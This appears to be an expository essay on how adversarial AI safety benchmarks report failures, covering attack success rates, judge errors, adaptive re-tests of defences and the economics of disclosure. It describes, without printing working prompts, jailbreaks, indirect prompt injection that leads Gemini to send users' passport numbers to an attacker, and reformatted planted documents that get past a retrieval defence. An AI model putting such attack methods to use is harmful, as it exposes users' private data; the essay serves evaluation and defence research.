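# Reporting failures in adversarial safety benchmarks: what authors disclose, how it is received, and what they withhold

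## What does it mean for a benchmark to report a failure?

An adversarial safety benchmark is a fixed procedure for attacking AI systems and measuring how often they produce output, or take actions, that their developers prohibit. Unlike tests of mathematics or programming, safety benchmarks give high scores to systems that decline to do certain things, and somebody has to decide which things count. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* For 79% of them, the main or only result was a proportion of passes and failures, and only 34% stated which risks they left out. The people who run adversarial benchmarks sometimes also build the systems they attack. When one of those systems fails, they have to decide how much of the failure to make public, and in what form.

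Suppose a team has built a filter for a chat assistant that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. To test it, the team writes 200 harmful requests, disguises each one in five ways, and sends the resulting 1,000 prompts to the assistant with the filter on. The filter blocks 850, and the assistant refuses another 90 and answers the remaining 60. The team must now choose what to publish about those 60.

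The system under test is the assistant together with its filter. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. The team's attack corpus consists of its 1,000 prompts and the templates and code that generated them. If 60 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 6%. Readers should expect some attempts to succeed. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition from a forthcoming revision of an international standard, which says that developers can make jailbreaks rarer and less damaging but cannot prevent them altogether.

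The 6% also depends on how successes are counted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that most published attack success rates, despite the name, give the share of goals that attackers reached, where a goal is the underlying harmful request. A goal usually counts as reached if any attempt on it succeeds. The invented team made five attempts per request, so its 60 successes fall on at least 12 requests and at most 60. Counted by goal, the same experiment gives a rate anywhere from 6% to 30%. More attempts also raise the rate by goal, even if the attack itself does not improve. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that succeeds 1%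 of the time, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

A judge also had to decide that those 60 answers were harmful. The judge may be a person, but in large tests it is nearly always another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks the provider's policy. Testers seldom have that ruling for every response, so they use the judge and accept some error.

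The filter and the judge can each make two kinds of error. For the filter, a miss is a harmful request that it lets through. All 1,000 prompts were harmful, so the 150 that the filter let through were all misses, though the assistant itself refused 90 of them. A false alarm is a harmless request that the filter blocks. The team sent no harmless requests, so its test could not measure false alarms, and a filter that blocked everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

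A miss is a harmful response that the judge fails to flag, which makes the system under test look safer than it is. A false alarm is a harmless response that the judge flags, which makes the system look less safe than it is. Suppose two members of the team read all 150 responses. They find that the assistant only rephrased the request in 20 of the 60 supposed successes, and that it apologised and then answered in 5 of the 90 supposed refusals, so the true number of successes is 60 − 20 + 5 = 45.

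Errors of this kind can be much larger in practice. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language that models have had little training on. The attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when judged only by whether the response contained refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by a language model with written scoring criteria. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the three attacked models, 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, though the researchers had not validated the language-model judge in this setting either.

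What we can conclude from the 6% also depends on whether the attacks were static or adaptive. The team's attacks were static, because it wrote its prompts before the test and did not change them. In an adaptive attack, a tester would watch which prompts the filter blocked and rework them until something passed. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call adaptive attacks dynamic and define them as methods that search repeatedly against the live target. A prompt that a language model has rewritten still counts as static if that model never sees the target's reply.

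Timm and colleagues, who work with the research nonprofit FAR.AI, used only static attacks. They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning single techniques that work across a wide range of prohibited requests, and counted a technique if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains of severe misuse. They found none against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns readers not to take this as a certificate of safety, because it covers only the attacks the testers ran. The same caution applies to the invented team's 6%, which covers only attackers who use ready-made prompts and give up if these fail.

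### A defence, a model or a judge

What a failure means to a reader depends on what the authors built and have a stake in. The invented team built a defence. The readers most interested in it might install the filter in front of another assistant, perhaps one that refuses less often by itself. For them the 150 misses matter more than the 60 successes, and the kinds of request it missed show where they would need a second layer of protection. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent safeguards for much the same reason, since one can catch what another misses.

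If the team worked for the company that sells the assistant, the 60 answers would matter most, because customers usually cannot rearrange the parts of a product they rent and anyone with an account could try the same prompts today. Customers also want to know how the product compares with its rivals, but the seller rarely tells them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* observes that AI companies have tended to describe their safeguards in their own terms and to compare each model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can mislead even when every figure is correct. Timm and colleagues ran the same expert-designed attacks against two successive models from xAI, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The number of universal jailbreaks for biological threats fell from ten to zero, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed comparable or rose. A company that published only the biological result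 would have wrongly suggested that the repair was complete.

A failing judge is a different problem because its errors affect every figure in the benchmark, including those for systems that other people built. For the jailbreak benchmark of MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on 921 responses with known correct labels. One missed 84.8% of harmful responses but flagged only 1.3% of harmless ones. Another missed 11.4% of harmful responses but flagged 75.9% of harmless ones. They chose a judge that missed 17.1% of harmful responses and flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. They published both figures and stated that this accuracy would not be good enough for the finished version. MLCommons adds in its question-and-answer page on the benchmark that the error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

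If the 29.7% held throughout the benchmark, a system that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail about three times in ten. Goel and colleagues reply that the judge is stable and that they grade every system relative to a reference system under the same judge, so much of the noise cancels. That works only if the judge errs at similar rates and in similar directions on every system. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The average attack success rates still come out at 60% for one and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors fall in different directions.

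The largest audit of the problem among these works, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found them on average little better than chance. The labellers saw only responses that a further judge had already flagged, so plain refusals, which are easy to classify, were mostly absent. The result therefore describes contested cases and should not be read as a judge's accuracy over a whole benchmark. Contested cases are nonetheless the ones that decide an attack success rate. In one comparison the attack with the highest reported rate came out lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms. A reader who learns that a filter missed 150 prompts can go on trusting the test that revealed it, whereas news of a bad judge is a reason to reopen results that had seemed settled. (Readers can correct or bound a rate for such errors, provided that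 the authors publish them.)

### Publishing the weakness and publishing the attack

The hypothetical team has two separate decisions to make. Weakness disclosure means publishing that a system fails, how often, and on what kind of case. Attack disclosure means publishing the prompts or methods that make it fail. The team can make either disclosure without the other, though people often speak of "releasing the results" as if it were a single act.

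The team could publish the 6% and note that most of the 60 successes concerned fraud, without printing any prompts. Goel and colleagues did something similar. Across 39 text-based systems, the share of responses their judge counted as safe fell from 79.89% without attacks to 60.07% with them. They also reported the fall for each category of harm, including 25.71 percentage points for hate and 6.41 for sexual content. They numbered the attack techniques instead of naming them, described them privately to the owners of the tested systems, and chose not to cite the papers the techniques came from.

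They also withheld the names of the systems. The public results page from MLCommons lists grades for 39 systems, 35 of which dropped at least one grade under attack, but customers cannot tell which grade belongs to the system they use. A report can therefore describe the kind of failure in detail without identifying the systems that failed. The benchmark was still a draft, and MLCommons policy required anonymous results at that stage.

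The reverse case is common outside formal benchmarks. Someone finds a prompt that works, posts it with a screenshot, and never counts how often it fails. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a legitimate version, in which testers attack a system to produce an "existence proof", an example of bad behaviour nobody had anticipated, without trying to measure anything. Such an example can be very useful to a developer, but, as Nguyen and colleagues note, it shows that a vulnerability exists without showing how consistently the attack succeeds or how much effort it takes. If the invented team posted one of its 60 prompts and nothing else, readers would have a working attack but couldn't tell whether the filter fails 6% of the time or 60%.

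Authors can also disclose part of an attack. Timm and colleagues named the models, gave the number of universal jailbreaks for each model and domain, and described the building blocks of their attacks in general terms. Many of these building blocks came from public forums and code repositories. They printed two abridged transcripts that showed the harmful goal and the model's response but left out the jailbreak, and sent the unredacted transcripts to the companies concerned. FAR.AI also kept some attacks out of its tests. It is hard to say how much a general description of an attack helps an attacker. Timm and colleagues expect the exact wording of a public prompt to become less effective as companies patch against it, while the mechanism behind it keeps working in a new form. If so, a paragraph explaining why an attack works may help an attacker more than the prompt itself.

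Readers still have good reason to want the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 requests that another research group had published as harmful. That group had reported success rates above 80% against two OpenAI models in the political activities category. Of the ten requests in that category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven were borderline, and two were plainly permissible. The rate was high partly because the category included requests that a model had no need to refuse, which readers could not have learned from the percentage alone.

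Those requests were undisguised and fairly safe to print. The invented team could likewise publish its 200 requests, and readers could then check whether each deserved blocking. They still could not check whether the disguises were competent, whether the 60 successes were really one trick repeated, or whether the filter would give the same result on a second run. For that they would need all 1,000 prompts, including the 60 that work today against every assistant that uses the filter and perhaps against others. Those 60 are also the only ones useful to someone who wants to misuse the assistant.

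## Why are authors' reports about their own systems doubted?

People who build a system usually run the first test of it, and in fields where researchers have checked, that test tends to favour the builders. *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011) describes this problem in computational biology, where referees and journals often require the inventors of a new method to compare it with existing ones, which makes the inventors "judge, jury and executioner". Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers whose authors had assessed their own methods, and found none that presented a method as good but not the best. The choice of measure explains part of this. Most authors who claimed the best performance used only one or two measures, and when authors used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

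A blog post of the same name, Simply Statistics' *The self-assessment trap* (2011), describes a genome informatics meeting where every speaker who presented a program for aligning short stretches of DNA showed a table that ranked the speaker's own program first and a rival, Bowtie, second. The blogger concluded that Bowtie was the best of them. Readers can learn something from a biased table, though mostly about the systems its authors had no reason to favour.

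A high rate of wins for new methods does not prove bias, because the new methods may be better. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) therefore tracked the same pairs of methods across 27 studies of ways to clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced a new method, it beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons, or 94.7%. When researchers who had developed neither method later compared the same pairs, the newer one won 64.3% of 77 comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Two equally good methods would each win about half the time, so the newer methods probably were better, but less reliably than their inventors had suggested.

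The direction of this gap is more reliable than its size. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, the person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a new method, and they could not calculate confidence intervals because the comparisons overlapped. Some of the gap may not be bias. Inventors know best how to run their own method, and later researchers may test it under conditions the inventors did not have in mind. In a doctoral thesis at Munich, Sauer designed an experiment to separate these explanations by re-testing two methods, each on the setup that the other's inventors had used.

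### Re-tests of published defences, 2018 to 2025

Adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on learned systems, has a worse record. For years the field mostly studied adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker alters very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers score a defence by its accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. Unlike with attack success rates, a higher score is better.

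In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences withstood an attacker who knows the whole system. Within each paper's own limits on how far an attacker may change an image, the re-testers defeated six defences completely and one partly. These seven made it hard for a standard attack to work out which way to change an image, but images that would fool the classifier still existed. The table gives the accuracy under attack for five of the nine.

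| Defence | Inventors' figure | Figure from Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values, plus training on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming images before classification | over 60% | 0% |
| Randomly resizing and padding images | 32.8% | 0% |
| Restoring images with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Training on images that fooled an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

Training on attacked images alone gave 47%, so adding the recoding in the first row had weakened the classifier. The team that proposed random resizing had considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The team in the last row had claimed only a low figure, which held up. Athalye and colleagues said the figure was low because the team had run a strong attack on its own system.

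Researchers largely responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defended classifiers were no more accurate under these attacks than an undefended one.

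Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and they reported every defence they had initially selected, whatever the outcome. Selective reporting therefore does not explain the thirteen failures, though a sample picked for variety does not give a failure rate for the whole field. The team needed no new techniques to break the defences. Many inventors had reused an adaptive attack that defeated an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

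Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences for language models were being tested less well than defences for image classifiers had been a decade earlier, because most developers reused a fixed set of known attacks. The team re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that a third party hides in material the model reads, such as an email). Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the re-test found rates above 90% for most.

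The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Against two defences that only rearrange or mark up the prompt, a benchmark's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed every time. Three of four separate filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON, which relies partly on attackers not knowing how it works, failed 76% of the time against an attack without that knowledge and 95% of the time against one with it. In an online attack competition, more than 500 participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

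These rates apply to a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to defeat each defence, and they think filters are still useful against casual misuse. Their attacks also had many tries at each goal, so the 96% for MetaSecAlign does not mean that 96 of 100 ordinary injections would work. Still, readers could not have learned from the 2% how the model would fare against a persistent attacker.

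### How a flattering figure comes about

Researchers can favour their own systems without being dishonest. Buchka and colleagues point out that researchers look for a bug when their own method does badly, but tend to accept the result when a competitor's does. The same habit affects how researchers test their own defences. A failed attack makes the defence look effective, so they have little reason to check whether the attack was working at all.

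Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran that check on a defence for image classifiers. They rebuilt the last stage of the classifier so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example close by, then ran the attack the inventors had used in their own evaluation. The attack passed only 60% of these tests, so it missed a large share of the known weaknesses. Its failures against the real defence were therefore poor evidence that the defence worked.

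Inventors can also tune a system to the test. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, call this probably the most subtle cause of over-optimism, because researchers naturally adjust a new method to the data they have during development. Public collections of jailbreaks are small, and the inventors of a defence often train on them or on similar examples. An attacker will deliberately look for cases unlike those in the collection. Nasr and colleagues observe that a system overfitted in this way may still be of some use in other areas of machine learning, but they found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

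A team that is free to choose its judge could also alter its result greatly without changing the system, because the candidate judges that Goel and colleagues compared for the MLCommons benchmark differed widely in how many harmful responses they missed. Nasr and colleagues say that attacks can fool the judge as well as the model, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

Readers also doubt these reports because authors can leave out runs. Suppose the invented team from the previous section tries ten versions of its filter, each on 100 fresh harmful prompts, and every version would let through 20% in the long run. By chance alone, the best of the ten will let through only about 14. If the team publishes only that version, readers will see an improvement that is likely to disappear in the next test. Re-testers omit runs too. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that inventors test their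 defences badly partly because earlier re-testers published only the attack that finally worked and left out the failed attempts, so they described their own search from start to finish.

### Refusals that the guardrail did not produce

A stronger attack would have exposed most of the overclaims described so far, but *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) identifies one that it would not have exposed. The paper studies guardrails, which are filters like the invented team's. Researchers usually add the prompts a guardrail blocks to those the model behind it refuses, and credit the guardrail with the total. Anyone who runs the test can easily separate the two, because a guardrail gives a fixed reply when it blocks something. The invented team's filter blocked 850 prompts and the team's assistant refused 90 more, so the filter accounted for about 90% of the total.

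Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted how many harmful requests were stopped by a text-only guardrail and how many by the model behind it. They tested two open-weight models, using 100 prompts for each combination. When the harmful request was inside an image, the guardrail blocked nothing and every refusal came from the model. When the request was disguised text, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41–45% of the prompts stopped. When the experimenters gave the guardrail the undisguised request, it blocked 98 prompts and its share rose to 99%. All three setups would have the same description in the usual results table.

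In real use, a guardrail receives only the disguised version of an attacker's request, but some evaluation code gives it the plain version instead. The code has a single prompt field, which cannot hold both the attacker's text and the underlying request recorded in the benchmark. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found the same limitation in four other released test programs and in the benchmark itself, so even a careful researcher who reuses the code can make this mistake without noticing. Testing with a better disguise would not reveal the mistake, because the guardrail never receives the disguised text. The error can be large. For another defence, ECSO, the largest measured drop in attack success rate was 63 points. When the defence received only what an attacker would send, the drop was 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

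A guardrail's share of the refusals does not show how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused the blocked prompts anyway. A system can also be safe with a useless guardrail if its model refuses reliably. This can become dangerous if a buyer moves the guardrail to a different model. In one test with harmful requests inside images, a system with a text-only guardrail refused 91 of 100 and a system with an image-reading guardrail refused all 100, but the text-only guardrail had blocked none of the requests and the image-reading one had blocked 99. In front of a more compliant model, attacks of this kind succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail, 59% and 61% with two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the image-reading one.

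### When the re-test is wrong

Inventors whose defence fails a re-test sometimes have a good reply. The image defence whose evaluation passed only 60% of the checks is a "self-ensemble", which combines a classifier's predictions for an image at several resolutions and from several of the classifier's internal layers. In the first version of the re-test, from late 2024, its accuracy under attack was near zero. One of the inventors replied in Fort (2025), *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. Under the usual rules, an attacker may change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The re-testers' attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the 8 steps from the result of the previous round instead of from the original image, so changes could reach 160 steps. In one example Fort printed, they reached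 83 and visibly damaged the image.

The re-testers accepted the criticism in December 2024 and corrected the attack. The revised paper, by Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, also includes results from a second team that had been testing the defence separately. On one standard set of images, accuracy fell from 48% under the inventors' attack to 14% under the corrected one, and on another from 62% to 11%. Fort reports a preliminary figure above 20% on the first set, but for a stronger version of the defence, so it is not directly comparable with the 14%. Under the corrected attack, the defence does better than the first re-test suggested but still much worse than originally claimed.

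Fort also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and most people chose the same wrong label as the model. If a change to an image also misleads people, it may have altered what the image shows. But two images are weak evidence, and Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found that only some of their successful changes looked like the wrong object.

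Re-testers also benefit from breaking a defence, since a paper that does so will probably attract more attention than one that fails to. They are a small group, too. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all four re-tests of defences described here, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote three. Still, other people can check an attack more easily than a claim of safety. Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack shows that a defence fails, whereas its inventors would have to show that no attack can succeed. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or attacked images to the inventors of all thirteen defences. The inventors of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other did not reply. Fort found the mistake in the self-ensemble re-test by trying to reproduce the attack and then reading the re-testers' code.

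## Why would authors publish where their own system misses?

Inventors who expect a re-test can publish their failures before a critic does. Economists have a more general argument for publishing, which holds even without a critic, that people treat silence as bad news. Hotz and Xiao, who study how firms disclose product quality, trace the argument to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who arrived at it independently in 1981. If a firm knows and can prove how good its product is, but keeps quiet, customers who cannot judge the product for themselves will suspect that the firm has something to hide.

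Suppose four teams have built filters that miss 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of harmful requests. Readers know these four rates but not which team has which. If all four teams stay silent, readers expect each filter to miss the average, 9%. The teams with the 1% and 5% filters look worse than they are, so they publish. Readers can then tell that a silent team has either the 10% or the 20% filter, and they expect it to miss 15%. The team with the 10% filter then does better by publishing too. Only the team with the 20% filter stays silent, and readers can work out its rate anyway.

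Economists call this process unravelling. It explains why authors might publish unflattering figures as well as good ones. The 10% filter is worse than average, but its team still gains by publishing that figure, because readers would otherwise assume 15%. The teams don't need to be especially honest, but they do need to have measured their miss rates and to be able to publish them without other drawbacks. Readers must also be able to trust the figures and draw the right conclusion when a team publishes nothing. Published safety tests often don't meet these conditions.

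### Why silence often works

Readers may not know whether a team ran a test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. One answer is that shareholders cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

The same problem changes the result for the filters. Suppose there are eight teams, two for each miss rate, and only one team in each pair has tested its filter. The four teams that ran no test have nothing to publish. If the tested 20% team also stays silent, the five silent teams' filters miss 11.2% on average, so readers expect that rate from any silent team. The tested 10% team still publishes, but readers now assume the tested 20% team's filter is much better than it is. If only one team in five had run the test, readers would expect about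 9.7% from a silent team, and the tested 10% team would stay silent too.

Readers can't distinguish a team that ran an adaptive attack, disliked the result and published only its result against static attacks from a team that never tried an adaptive attack. They could learn more from a missing result if authors had to list the tests they had run.

Publishing can also hurt a team. Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Robert Verrecchia's 1983 result that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better a firm's news must be before the firm discloses it. Suppose that publishing hurts each of the four original teams as much as adding 6 points to its miss rate would. The 1% team still publishes, because it gains 8 points over the 9% average. Readers then expect 11.7% from the others, so the 5% team gains 6.7 points and publishes too. Readers now expect 15% from the remaining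 two, but the 10% team would gain only 5 points, less than the harm from publishing, so it stays silent. If the harm were 7 points, the 5% team would also stay silent.

Richardson also describes Verrecchia's later result that firms disclose information more readily when it is more precise, because withholding it then does them more damage. A safety team could therefore find it easier to withhold a rough miss rate based on a small test and an unreliable judge than a precise one based on a large test.

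In both of these accounts, readers still draw the right conclusion from what they know. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people do this, using a laboratory game for pairs of players. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more when the guess was high, so a perfectly sceptical receiver would guess 1 if the sender said nothing.

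In Jin and colleagues' game, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, which they predicted accurately on average. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders stayed silent. The game leaves out careers, customers and lawyers, but it shows that people can profit from withholding bad news even when everyone knows they have it.

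In the example with four filters, if readers kept expecting 9% from every silent team, both the 10% and the 20% team would benefit from silence. Readers of safety papers get little feedback that might make them more sceptical, since they usually learn what a team left out only when someone re-tests the system.

### What authors gain and lose

Another reason for authors to admit failures is that doing so narrows their claims, and narrower claims are harder to refute. In the 2018 re-test of image defences, one team's modest claim held up, while much stronger claims by other teams did not.

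A team can also publish a failure to get other people's help fixing it, or to explain it before a critic does. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Such fixes depend on someone having the skill and time to make them, and a developer can get much of the same help privately.

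Authors sometimes have less choice about what they disclose. The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks whether they discuss the limitations of their work. One sentence about small datasets can satisfy that question, so it does not guarantee a useful account of failures. A regulator could demand the miss rate itself. Hotz and Xiao point out that voluntary and mandatory disclosure may lead to different outcomes. In the example with costs, a mandatory rule would make the teams with the 10% and 20% filters report miss rates they would otherwise withhold.

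Companies have more to lose than university researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that a company may prefer not to acknowledge a jailbreak report, citing legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. They also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. The testimony shows that at least one developer worries about liability, but it doesn't establish why any particular company stayed silent about a report. An understaffed safety team could also be the reason.

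Bad publicity also deters disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers like to advertise models that withstood outside testers, so a confirmed universal jailbreak damages their reputation. A rival can look safer by comparing its own untested product with a company's published failures. Authorities may also act on an admission. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak.

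Barton-Cooper and Gleave are not neutral. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and both want an independent organisation to receive and grade jailbreak reports. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but they do not measure how often these incentives change what a company publishes.

General ratings of openness suggest that developers disclose little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they make public about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some questions and added companies between editions, so some of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy. The index also covers topics such as training data and computing power, and a company could score well on these without publishing any miss rates.

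Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a rating closer to safety testing, the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Its expert panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which means their tests vary in validity and involve little outside input. Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, a D−.

### Google's tests of Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind published a detailed account of how its own models fail. The researchers tested whether an attacker could steal a user's private information by hiding instructions in an email or calendar entry. Each test included an invented conversation containing private information, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or meeting, and the model read the attacker's text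 while doing so. The attack succeeded only if Gemini correctly used one of its tools to send the right information to the attacker.

The attackers had to write one text that worked across many conversations without knowing the private information. Shi and colleagues developed each text on one set of conversations, tested it on another, and reported each method's most successful text. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting, and a highly successful text cost less than $10 to produce.

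They then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and tried three attack methods against each. They compared attack texts developed against the undefended model with adaptive ones, which the same methods developed against the defended model. The adaptive texts did at least as well in 16 of the 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defence gave the attack misleading signals as it searched for a better text. An adaptive test can therefore understate a weakness too, so a careful tester would report the higher of the two success rates.

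Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. It first tested the new model on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on the old model and 18% of the time on the new one. Google then ran adaptive attacks that tried to obtain a passport number through the email and calendar tools.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
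|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search through rewritten texts | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Rewriting guided by a second model's criticism | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Adding random text and keeping what helps | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at the 18%. But the gap between 18% and 94.6% does not measure the effect of adaptation alone. The static set covered five tools and three kinds of private information, while each adaptive figure covers one tool and one kind, and is the best result from several attempts at writing a text. The attacks that Google used in training also included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may partly explain why the new model did better with email.

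Google's summary makes these results look better than the table does. Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in attack success, which matches the average fall in percentage points across the six pairs of figures. Much of that fall comes from the method that adds random text, which nearly stopped working. A real attacker would choose the method that works best, and for the calendar the best method's success rate fell by only 5.4 points. The report gives both the average and the separate figures, so readers can compare them.

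The admission was easier because the worst results belonged to a model that Google was already replacing, and the tests left out the additional safeguards in the public product. Google could also offer a partial remedy. When the team added an instruction warning the model not to reveal private information, the calendar attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may be hard to use in a real product, because users sometimes want the model to share their data.

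Even so, the 94.6% was an awkward figure to publish about a new model. Shi and colleagues also suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater capability may have weakened its defences, since models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack. A company that sells more capable models has no obvious commercial reason to disclose this.

### A defence whose layers failed together

The failure reported in *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) was more damaging to the paper's original idea. The team, from the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur, set out to protect systems that look up documents before answering a question. An attacker can plant false documents in the collection so that the system finds them and repeats their claims. TriShieldRAG's three layers of protection screen documents when they enter the collection, rank retrieved documents by trustworthiness, and compare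 answers from three language models made by different companies.

The defence uses several layers because an attack has to get past all of them. If each of three layers missed 20% of attacks, and their errors were independent, an attack would pass all three 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The static test seemed to support the design. On a collection of 2.68 million passages, planted documents from an earlier study succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% of the time with it.

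Mohanty and colleagues then changed the formatting of the planted documents, but not the false claims, and got all 500 documents they tested past the first layer. The defence no longer provided any measurable protection. On the same collection, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence and 56% without it. On a second collection, the rates were 85% and 86%. The reformatting did make the attack less effective against the undefended system on the first collection, where it had succeeded 79% of the time in the static test.

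The blind spot in the paper's subtitle is that the second and third layers both rely on the same retrieved documents. Once false documents dominate that set, they can mislead the ranking and all three language models at once, so agreement among the models no longer indicates a correct answer. In one set of results, the models' agreement reached 0.96 (1 is complete agreement) while attacks succeeded almost 99% of the time.

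The team also corrected its own theory, which had predicted that the later layers would recover the right answer as long as false documents made up less than half of those retrieved. The protection broke down at about 21% on the main collection, and at 25% and 56% on two others. One false document among five is therefore close to the limit on the main collection, and attacks at that level succeeded 13% of the time. With two among five, the rate rose to 42%.

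These authors had less to lose than Google. They had no customers to alarm, and the failure made their paper more interesting than one presenting another defence with a 1% attack success rate. They list the negative result among their contributions, and they released their code and the method for testing whether documents evade the first layer. One passage still describes the adaptive test as future work, which suggests they added the test after writing much of the paper. If they had stopped before that test, they could have published a favourable result, and readers could not have known what was missing.

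### Small admissions and large omissions

A cynical reader might suspect that authors admit a small fault so that nobody looks for a large one, and the theory of disclosure partly supports this suspicion. A system can have many faults, and each may need its own test. If readers know about only some of those tests, a team can publish the results readers expect and withhold the rest. The invented team with a 6% attack success rate could appear candid by discussing its 60 successful attacks at length while withholding an adaptive test in which attacks succeeded 90% of the time.

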